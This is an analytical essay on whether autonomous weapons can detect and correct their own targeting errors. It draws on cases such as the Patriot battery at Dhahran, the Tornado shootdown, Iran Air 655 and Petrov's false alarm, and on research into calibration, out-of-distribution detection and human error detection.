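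Autonomous weapons will probably often be unable to recognise their own errors. To notice an error, a system needs a signal that changes when the system is wrong. If its sensor readings are the same for a tank and a harvester, more computing won't distinguish the two. The signal must also be independent of whatever caused the error, just as someone who suspects that their watch is slow can't check by looking at it again. And a weapon seldom receives information about whom it hit, sometimes because, like the Harpy, it destroys itself in the attack. After an attack on the wrong object, the weapon or identical ones used later may therefore attack similar objects with the same confidence.

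The need for a differing signal is hard to dispute. Independence is a matter of degree, since comparing two sensors that both fail in fog can still reveal a wiring fault in one of them. The claim about feedback is the most open to challenge, because it depends on a weapon's equipment and communication links, which engineers can change.

### The friendly aircraft over Iraq

On 24 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system, through which aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have prevented the mistake, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The operator approved the shot.

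Scharre remarks that the Patriot "was not aware that it had shot down a friendly aircraft", because it lacked the sensors and cognitive ability to make that assessment. More information would have been enough for it to recognise the error, although the word "aware" may suggest that it also needed consciousness. A hostile missile would have approached on the radar, given no friendly identification and vanished when the interceptor reached it. The Tornado presumably looked the same in the battery's readings, since a friendly aircraft whose identification system has failed gives no identification either.

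A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Scharre thinks the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could well have recurred, and that a Patriot nobody could stop could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The people who intervened had information from outside the battery, at least the news that a Tornado was missing.

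A lack of feedback can also create a new fault. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes bursting, a problem that troubled engineers in the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting its estimates of how the plant it regulates will respond. If the plant runs steadily for a long time, its readings carry too little information to keep those estimates accurate, and they drift. The drift goes unnoticed until the controller suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillations supply the missing information, so the estimates recover and the plant becomes steady again. The controller can correct itself because its readings show the effects of its error. A weapon usually receives no such readings after a targeting error.

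### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

When the radar detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where it should appear next. This area is called the range gate. The system then processed only what the radar picked up inside the gate. If it found an object there, it classed the object as a confirmed Scud.

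The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the program had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits. The conversion therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, which accumulated to about 0.0034 seconds an hour at 36,000 ticks an hour.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
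|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, and these figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift after 100 hours roughly 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and Army officials said the Patriot would lose a Scud after about 20, once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent.

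When a program subtracts one reading of a slow clock from another, most of the error should cancel out. GAO does not explain why it didn't, but presumably different parts of the program converted the time differently.

The fault did not show in the battery's readings. The system would also have found an empty range gate if the first detection had been false. The radar was probably still receiving echoes from the real Scud, but the system discarded everything outside the gate, including the evidence that the gate was in the wrong place. The computer had no second clock to check against, and it was doing the arithmetic as its designers had written it. They had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, against aircraft and cruise missiles much slower than a Scud.

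The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February they gave the US Army data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

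Dhahran shows how a system can be completely wrong while all its parts are consistent with one another. The fault was easy to find for anyone who compared the gate's position with the missile's. The case does not show much about autonomy, because a crew relying on the same screens would also have missed the Scud. It was also not an unintended engagement, since the Patriot did not fire and the Iraqis meant to do harm.

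### Built-in tests and second sensors

The simplest remedy is a built-in test. A drone can check before launch, and repeatedly in flight, that its camera is sending pictures, its memory holds what the software wrote to it and each motor draws the expected current. Such tests need few resources and catch many broken parts, but they compare the machine with its design, so they miss faults in the design itself. A routine check of the computer at Dhahran could have passed every component. A test comparing its clock with an accurate one would have caught the drift, but somebody would have had to anticipate the need for it. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems.

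Another remedy is to compare sensors that work in different ways. If a camera detects a tank and a thermal sensor detects nothing warm, at least one of them is misleading. This works well for simple quantities such as speed or height, where engineers know how closely two readings should match.

Disagreement between sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which reading to trust. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. With three sensors, a system can use the majority reading, but this fails if the same cause makes two of them wrong. Suppose that two sensors each misidentify 5 per cent of objects. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same object in 0.25 per cent of cases. If smoke or a good decoy causes both to misidentify 2 per cent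 of objects, they will be wrong together at least eight times as often. Separately written programs can also share mistakes.

Agreement between sensors also helps identify a target only to the extent that targets and non-targets differ in what the sensors measure. A camera, a thermal sensor and a radar may all correctly register a large, warm metal vehicle that is actually a harvester.

### What a confidence score can reveal

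Recognition software gives each label a confidence score, but the score is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the software is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often its labels are right. In calibrated software, labels with a score of 0.83 are right 83 per cent of the time.

Engineers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the software's answers into groups with similar scores, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

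calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n_b* the number in group *b*. Suppose that software labels 100 objects as tanks. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 54 of those, or 90 per cent, are tanks. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.7, but only 20 of those, or 50 per cent, are tanks. The calibration error is

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.08.

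On average the scores are off by 8 percentage points. Engineers can correct this by making the software report 0.5 where it used to report 0.7.

Now suppose the army moves the original software to a district full of unfamiliar harvesters. It again labels 100 objects as tanks, with 60 scores of 0.9 and 40 of 0.7, but only 24 of the first group and 8 of the second are tanks. The calibration error is now 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, although the software's output is the same in both districts. Only someone who has inspected the objects can calculate this error, and a weapon in flight has no one to do that.

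Good calibration also has limits in familiar conditions. It describes groups of answers, so if software is right about 90 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9, those scores can't be used to identify the 10 per cent it got wrong. Well-calibrated software can also be useless. If ten objects in 1,000 are tanks, a program that gives every object a 0.01 chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the tanks from the other objects.

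### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to flag inputs unlike those a model was trained on. If such a method worked well, a weapon could detect unfamiliar conditions even without a way to check whether a particular label was wrong. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of them measure something other than whether an input is unlike the training data.

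Many of these detectors measure uncertainty. They flag an input as unfamiliar if the model gives similar scores to several of the labels it has learned. But a model trained only to tell cars from trucks may give a dog a high score as a truck because the dog has some feature it associates with trucks, so the detector misses it. The detector can also flag an ordinary photograph that shows two kinds of object, because the model may give both labels similar scores.

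Other detectors measure how far an input's features, the model's internal description of it, are from those of the training examples. But a model learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A standard distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

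They also tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set each uncertainty-based detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. At that setting, the detectors also accepted an average of more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images.

The brittle weapon from the earlier example errs on 1 per cent of familiar cases and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so it makes about 30 errors in 1,000 cases if 50 of them are unfamiliar. A detector that blocks 5 per cent of familiar cases and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones would reduce this to about 21 errors, assuming that the blocked cases are no more error-prone than others of their kind. It would block about 68 cases, including about 48 familiar ones in which the weapon would almost always have been right. Such a detector is worth having, but it falls well short of reliably identifying the cases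 the weapon would get wrong. The rates come from everyday photographs, so a military system could do better or worse.

Li and colleagues found weaknesses in several natural fixes. Some designers train a model to give low-confidence answers on a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection in most of the team's tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images, which a model should handle, fell by more than 10 per cent. Others add a category for "anything else". The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Designers also commonly train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The team found that this warning becomes less useful as the familiar training data grows, because the models become more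 confident in their answers.

They also identify a conflict between two design goals. A recogniser should still label a dusty tank as a tank, so designers train it to ignore dust. But a detector that relies on the recogniser's output is supposed to pick up the dust.

### When detection can be learned at all

Behind these experiments is a mathematical question: can any method learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone? In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, showed that no method can do so in general. They assume that a share α of the inputs a system meets in use is unfamiliar. The risk of a detector *h*, roughly how often it errs, is

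R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h),

where *R_in* is its risk on familiar inputs and *R_out* its risk on unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk as its supply of familiar examples grows. It must do this for every situation under consideration, and their main results require it whatever the value of α.

A machine cannot learn the best rule for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two overlap. For example, a blurred shape under netting could be a known type of tank or an unknown type of lorry. The best rule is to accept the shape as familiar if unknown lorries are rare and to reject it if they are common, but the training examples contain no information about how common they are.

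Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar examples do not overlap. Roughly, a finite set of familiar examples fits many possible borders between the familiar and the unfamiliar, and the examples do not show which is right. They also proved that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches the same conclusion using a second measure of performance.

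Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They note that detectors work reasonably well in practice and suspect that the theory had demanded too much. When they drop the requirement that a fixed number of examples suffice for every situation, they find that detection is learnable whenever at least some minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A lack of overlap is not enough, even under this weaker standard.

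The optimists and pessimists disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A detector can learn to flag inputs that are far from its training data, such as a picture of static. It is much less reliable with inputs close to that data, which include most of the things a weapon is likely to attack by mistake. For example, a harvester in a field looks far more like a tank in a field than static does. An enemy who builds decoys will also try to make them as realistic as he can afford.

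### Separate monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a system while it operates and can override it. It is usually much simpler than the system it watches. A monitor on a drone might block any attack outside a set boundary without analysing the target.

Some air defences already have something like this. C-RAM, which protects American bases against rockets and mortar rounds, tracks friendly aircraft and automatically marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each. Scharre considers this tracking more precise and reliable than a person's, though a person must still approve every shot. The sector would stop C-RAM from firing at a friendly aircraft even if the software that classifies incoming objects mistook it for a rocket.

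*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes a 1988 robot design in which a monitor looked for obstacles that the planning step had not recognised. Later designs divide a robot's possible situations into safe, warning and catastrophic ones, and intervene at the warning stage.

The robot's designers have to draw up those categories, and Gleirscher notes that the categories often cover only fragments of what can happen. Designers can treat an unlabelled situation as safe until they find a danger in it, as he does, or as dangerous until they have shown it to be safe, which he says can be too restrictive. The permissive choice may be sensible for a farm robot, but it lets a weapon attack in situations that nobody has considered. With the strict choice, a weapon may hardly ever attack.

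A monitor can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what a system does instead of diagnosing its faults. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, whatever the reason, and Scharre reports that more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. A weapon could stop after a set number of attacks. Such a cap would limit the harm from a fault, but it couldn't distinguish a malfunction from a battlefield with many real targets.

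Monitors can also be wrong when their inputs are wrong. A drone that calculates its position from a jammed satellite signal may be outside its boundary while both its navigation system and its monitor show it inside.

### The price of holding fire

Once a weapon has some measure of its uncertainty, it can abstain from attacking unless that uncertainty is small. The simplest way to do this is to raise the threshold. Suppose the drone in the earlier example, which examined 1,000 objects including ten tanks, also encounters five harvesters of a type missing from its training pictures, and most of them score about 0.95. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

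| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Ordinary objects attacked | Harvesters attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 spares most of the ordinary objects but none of the harvesters. Protecting most of the harvesters requires a threshold so high that the drone misses eight of the ten tanks. Abstention works well against errors with low scores, but avoiding confident errors means giving up most of the real targets. An army that has paid for the drones will be reluctant to set the threshold that high.

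Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A drone over farmland can fly on, return or crash in an empty field. A missile defence system that holds fire in doubtful cases may let a missile through, and for the soldiers at Dhahran inaction was the dangerous outcome. The software can refer such cases to an operator in a semi-autonomous weapon, but not in a fully autonomous one.

### Whether current models notice their mistakes

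Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the features that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They recommend this kind of training when detectors have to rely on a recognition model.

But the improvement was slow in the hardest cases. The largest model they tested was a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet. They trained a simple classifier on its features, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even this classifier finished more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score, so the features did not contain all the necessary information. The best practical detector did worse still. Detection was no easier with language. One model was 96.3 per cent accurate at identifying whether one sentence followed from another. But on two unfamiliar collections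 of text, detectors again set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs also accepted more than 90 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

A 2025 study of general-purpose models suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem soon, though it can't establish what the best military system of 2026 can do.

To correct an error, a system must work out what went wrong as well as notice that an input is unusual. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss two early attempts at this. Pandora, an addition to an image-captioning system, uses a simple model to predict what kind of mistake the captioning system will make on a given picture. The other attempt is a simulated household robot that explains its failures in sentences, for example that it could not reach an object because the object was too far away. About 90 per cent of its explanations were right, and they helped inexperienced users fix the problem.

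Both systems learned from failures that people had already identified, so they are best at recognising failures of the same kinds. Williams and Yampolskiy also warn that a wrong explanation can be worse than a bare malfunction signal, because it leads people to look for the fault in the wrong place. They compare this with experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres cannot share information, in which the left hemisphere confidently produced false explanations for actions that the right one controlled.

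Many current models can also review their own answers before finishing, which may catch a reasoning error or an overlooked detail. Review probably helps most when the model gets new information between attempts, such as an error message from a program it has written. When a drone reviews its label for a distant vehicle, it has the same pixels and the same training as before. Taking another picture from closer up or from a different angle would give it new evidence, which seems more promising than reflecting further on the old picture. But a closer picture does not help if the model has never learned what a harvester is.

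### Which faults a machine can recognise

Machines can recognise many of their own faults faster and more reliably than people do. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically. An Air France autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice had disabled the airspeed sensors. In both cases engineers had foreseen the problem and given the machine a way to detect it. Machines react to such signals without getting tired or distracted, which is one of the best arguments for automation.

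A weapon can therefore recognise a dead motor or a disconnected camera. It can also recognise a drifting clock or a wrong position if its makers have built in an independent reading and a comparison with it. The Dhahran fault was of this second kind. The wall in Zaporizhzhia probably was too, since a distance sensor could have detected an obstacle ahead, though a cheap drone may not carry one.

It is harder for a machine to recognise when smoke or darkness has made it unreliable. Software can easily measure that an image is dark or lacks contrast, but this only helps if someone has established how much darkness makes recognition unreliable. Even then, the weapon may detect a problem but misidentify it, as a Cruise self-driving car did in 2023 when it dragged a pedestrian after a collision.

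A weapon will usually fail to recognise that it has misidentified a target when the object produces the same readings on all its sensors as a real target would. The unfamiliar harvester and the friendly aircraft with a failed IFF are both examples. Better sensors or a data link to other units can allow the weapon to recognise some of these errors. The battery could have avoided shooting down the Tornado if it had received the positions of all friendly aircraft, although jamming can cut such data links.

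Extra sensors do not help when the software works as designed but does something its operators did not want. Suppose a weapon's software looks only for tanks, and it strikes a damaged tank whose crew has climbed out with raised hands. The software has labelled the tank correctly, with a high confidence score and consistent sensor readings. The weapon could register the strike as a mistake only if it had been programmed to take surrender into account and could recognise it.

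## How soldiers correct errors and why this does not transfer

A gunner who sees the crew of a damaged tank climb out with raised hands can stop firing, even if his orders didn't mention surrender. This is error correction, which means noticing that an action is or was wrong, stopping it, and acting differently next time. Psychologists find that people catch most of their small errors quickly but often fail to notice that they have misunderstood a whole situation. Some of the worst mistaken strikes began with such a misunderstanding. Many critics of autonomous weapons nonetheless assume that soldiers are good at correcting errors.

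### How people notice their errors

The British psychologist James Reason sorted errors by the stage at which they arise. He calls an error a mistake when the plan itself is wrong, a slip when the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, and a lapse when the person forgets part of it. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of making coffee. Boiling the water before pouring it into the coffee machine is a mistake, absent-mindedly pouring in milk is a slip, and forgetting about the coffee is a lapse.

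Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) uses a diary study of nearly 600 slips, lapses and mistakes to describe how people notice their errors. They can notice an error from the action itself, as when a typist feels that she has mistyped a letter before she looks at the screen. They can also notice it from an unexpected result, or because something stops them, such as a door that won't open with the wrong key. Sometimes another person has to point it out.

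A person can notice a slip as it happens because it conflicts with what he intended. A mistake goes to plan, so only its results or another person can reveal it. According to Sellen, results help only if the person expected something else, can perceive the effects, is paying attention to them, and connects the unexpected result with his own action. An artillery crew firing at a village over the horizon may meet none of these conditions.

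In 1984 the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood measured how often students caught their own errors while solving mathematical problems. The students made 327 errors, according to Panko's *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

| Kind of error | Share of errors that students caught unprompted |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a step wrongly, such as a miscalculation | 83% |
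| Choosing a wrong method | 48% |
| Higher-level mathematical errors | 25% |
| Skipping a step | 0% |

The students caught roughly two thirds of their errors. Errors in carrying out a step made up about 60 per cent of the total but only 29 per cent of those that remained at the end. Skipped steps made up another 29 per cent of the remaining errors, although they were only 9 per cent of the total.

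In an earlier experiment, Allwood and Montgomery's *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982) found that people caught 25 of their 56 errors. Most often, they noticed an extreme result because they knew roughly what a sensible answer would look like, not because they had rechecked the working.

Other people help catch errors, though less than one might hope. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, reports that a lone inspector finds 40 to 60 per cent of software faults and a group finds 70 to 80 per cent. If three inspectors each independently found half of the faults, together they would find 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent. So when groups of three or more find only 70 to 80 per cent, their members are probably missing some of the same faults.

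Outsiders are most useful when someone has misdiagnosed a situation. People in the middle of events become fixated on their first explanation, and Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Woods in which correcting a wrong diagnosis required someone new to the situation. But outsiders miss most errors. In a French study of piloting, also cited by Blavier and colleagues, observers detected about 30 per cent. The person who made the error also has to listen. Panko and a colleague saw teams of students building spreadsheets ignore some correct warnings from their own members. They called these cases Cassandra errors, after the prophetess whom nobody believed.

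Airlines have made this kind of checking standard practice. Berman and Dismukes (2010), who observed crews on 60 flights, describe checklists and mutual monitoring as crucial for catching malfunctions and human error. In interviews for Thomas's *Error Management Training*, 14 experienced pilots said they keep a mental picture of how the flight should be going, watch for deviations from it, and take a vague feeling of discomfort seriously.

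None of the people in these studies was under fire, and soldiers choosing targets may well do worse.

### What soldiers have that a weapon may lack

The argument that soldiers would stop errors which an autonomous weapon would continue has five premises.

1. Soldiers use knowledge from outside the task. Scharre gives the example of a soldier who receives target coordinates, sees that they are those of his own base, and dismisses them as an error.
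2. Soldiers can pause, ask someone, or refuse.
3. Their errors differ from person to person, so one may catch what another has missed.
4. They can change their behaviour after a single bad outcome.
5. A weapon built for a narrow task has none of these abilities unless someone builds them in.

If all five hold, an army that replaces soldiers with such weapons gives up some opportunities to correct errors. It doesn't follow that the weapons err more often than soldiers.

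The premises about soldiers are true only some of the time. Soldiers can ask for help only when they have time and someone who knows more is available. They differ from one another, but armies train them to react alike, and one bad briefing can mislead a whole unit. The premise about machines does not settle what means of correcting errors engineers could build into them.

### The church in Serbia

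On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon that an officer in the jet steers remotely using an infrared camera in the weapon's nose. The coordinates came from the air operations centre.

Pietrucha (2015), a US Air Force colonel who was among the airmen who later reviewed the video, describes what happened next in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough for the crew to see a tower, which they then recognised as part of a church. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. The video showed the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

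The crew noticed an unexpected result, worked out what it meant and stopped. Other crews then learned from it. Two weeks later Pietrucha led a mission on which four aircraft again found a church in their sights and ditched their weapons. A second group of four, which had been warned, found a private vehicle and what he calls "a busload of nuns", and brought their weapons home.

This is a good example of people changing their behaviour after one bad outcome, as the airmen learned to distrust their coordinates. But not everyone who needed to change did. Whoever supplied the targets sent crews to a church twice in two weeks, and the coordinates apparently got no better.

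Pietrucha concludes that fighter aircraft need people in the cockpit. A reply, War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, accuses him of conflating robots with warfighters, and the church case partly supports that criticism. The officer was guiding the weapon by video, which he could in principle have done from the ground. But Pietrucha says the link to a remotely piloted aircraft can lag by up to three seconds, and this officer had only three seconds left. If the crew had dropped a satellite-guided bomb they could neither watch nor abort, being in the cockpit wouldn't have helped them save the church.

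Five days earlier, an American weapons officer had also noticed an error, but too late to correct it. The officer was guiding a weapon by camera towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, also in Serbia, when a passenger train came into the picture. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said that the officer saw the train less than a second before impact. A second weapon, aimed at the other end of the bridge, also hit the train. At least ten people died.

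### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. As Scharre recounts, Petrov thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction instead. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

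Petrov reasoned like the people who noticed extreme values in their calculations. He compared the system's output with what he knew about nuclear strategy, knowledge that there was no reason to build into the system. He didn't find a fault in the satellite data itself. Scharre says that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

A programmer could have included a rule that treats a warning of fewer than, say, 20 missiles as a probable false alarm. But somebody would have had to think of that rule before sunlight reflecting off clouds triggered the false alarm in 1983. The rule would not have helped with a false alarm of 200 missiles, and an enemy who learned of it could have evaded it by launching fewer than 20.

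Petrov's success is weaker evidence for human correction in general. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and that it was lucky he was on duty that night because his colleagues were all professional soldiers, taught to obey orders. If he was right about them, they would have reported the same alarm to their superiors as an attack. That supports the premise that people differ, but it also means that having a person on duty was not enough to ensure the error was corrected. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with such a report.

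### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. According to the recordings, the airliner was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One had also linked it to a military code, which his equipment may have picked up from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the flight began. The investigators thought stress and fixation on an expected attack had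 led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The equipment may have contributed. Some later analysts point out that the airliner's track number changed during the encounter, so an officer who asked about the old number could have received the altitude of a different aircraft.

In Reason's terms this was a mistake, since the crew carried out a plan that would have been reasonable if the aircraft had been a fighter. But an officer aboard the Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain of a nearby American frigate had judged it no threat. The crew also tried to check by radioing warnings to the aircraft. The airliner didn't answer, probably because its pilots didn't realise the warnings were meant for them, and the silence fitted what the crew already believed. The Vincennes fired about seven minutes after the Airbus took off.

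Software that did not fire on any aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code would have spared Iran Air 655, but also an enemy fighter doing the same.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

The Vincennes crew at least believed they were under attack. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that were no threat to them. The helicopters were carrying officials on a mission in the same zone, and all 26 people on board died.

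The pilots had picked up the helicopters on radar and queried them electronically, but had not received a steady friendly reply. The Black Hawk crews were using the wrong code for that area. The lead pilot then flew past and identified them as Hinds, Soviet-made helicopters that Iraq also operated. The Black Hawks' extra fuel tanks, carried on stub wings, made them look more like Hinds. The wingman flew past too and radioed that he could see two helicopters, which the leader took as agreement that they were Hinds. A radar plane crew responsible for controlling aircraft in the zone had tracked the Black Hawks earlier but did not warn the pilots.

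This case is stronger evidence against the argument for soldiers than the Vincennes, because almost everything the argument relies on was available. The pilots had several minutes, could check each other's judgement, and could ask a supervising crew. But they expected to be the first friendly aircraft in the zone that morning, and each person seems to have taken somebody else's silence or vague reply as confirmation. Having more people check a decision adds little protection if they all start from the same wrong assumption.

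Such errors are common enough to show up in casualty counts. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24 per cent. The share is high partly because the Iraqi army killed so few Americans. If it had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 per cent of the total. The share is therefore an unreliable measure of how often soldiers err, though it is sometimes used as one.

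### The objection that critics idealise soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security at the University of Copenhagen, would say that the Vincennes and the Black Hawks are much better guides to human soldiers than Petrov is. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and reliably does what he decides to do. "That idealized individual, however, does not exist," he writes. Bias, stress, anger and physical limits distort people's judgement, most of all in the danger and uncertainty of combat. He thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever will.

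Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had made a similar argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence when a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger after a friend's death, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also thinks a robot could avoid scenario fulfilment, the tendency to force new information into an expected story, which he names as a likely factor aboard the Vincennes. He is describing robots that engineers might build and doesn't claim that existing weapons behave this well.

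This is a serious objection as far as the frequency of errors goes. Fatigue, revenge and panic cause wrong strikes, and critics cannot dismiss them by citing Petrov. The research on error detection also gives Heller some support, since people are worst at catching the errors that matter most here.

But his argument, like Arkin's, is mainly about who errs less often. Who catches errors sooner is a separate question. Suppose that a share *e* of decisions to attack is wrong, and that a share *c* of those errors is caught before anyone gets hurt. The share of decisions that end in a wrong strike is then

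*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that soldiers err 5 per cent of the time and catch 60 per cent of those errors, while a weapon errs 4 per cent of the time and catches 10 per cent. The soldiers would make wrong strikes in 2 per cent of cases and the weapon in 3.6 per cent, even though the weapon errs less often. To match the soldiers, the weapon would have to err no more than about 2.2 per cent of the time.

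If the soldiers catch only 25 per cent of their errors, which was the students' rate for higher-level mathematical errors, their wrong strikes rise to 3.75 per cent and the weapon does slightly better. The comparison can therefore depend on the soldiers' correction rate, which nobody has measured well in combat and which varies with the setting. Soldiers at a checkpoint in daylight can wait and shout a question, but a crew with seven minutes and a gunfight under way will catch far fewer errors.

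Heller's view could be right by this measure if machines became accurate enough. A weapon that erred 0.5 per cent of the time and corrected nothing would still make far fewer wrong strikes than the soldiers in either example. But the formula counts only errors caught before the strike, and when an error gets through, someone also has to stop it from happening again.

### Which parts of human correction engineers could copy

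Machines are already better than people at checking their own movements. Guidance software compares a weapon's course with the intended one many times a second, so the machine equivalent of a slip is often the easiest kind of error to fix. Engineers can also design a weapon to break off an attack, for example by crashing in a safe place or obeying an abort command.

A weapon with a data link can pause to ask a human, and one without a link can at least hold fire when its confidence scores are low. Noticing a bad result is harder but feasible. A second drone could film the target after each strike, and software could compare the scene with the expected one, such as a burning armoured vehicle and no crowd. This would meet Sellen's conditions for learning from results, except that somebody would still have to connect an unexpected result with its cause. An unexpected crowd could mean a wrong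 label, wrong coordinates or people who arrived after the launch, and each calls for a different correction.

Once engineers have a correction, they could spread it faster than any debrief by sending it to every weapon of the same type, whereas Pietrucha's crews had to watch a video or hear a warning. But finding the correction takes longer. The crews started to distrust their coordinates after one video, while a single wrong strike gives engineers only one new example for retraining a recognition model. They must then check that the retrained model has not become worse at something else. In the meantime, they could ban attacks in a certain area or on a certain type of object, which is crude but quick.

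It is less clear whether engineers can build weapons that use knowledge from outside the task, as soldiers do. They can list churches, hospitals and school buses as things not to hit, and software could probably have recognised the church in Serbia if its makers had included churches. Large general-purpose models contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without such a list. Given the infrared picture, one might well flag that the target looked more like a church than a radar. It is uncertain whether it would do so reliably, within nine seconds, on a computer small enough for a weapon and without being prompted.

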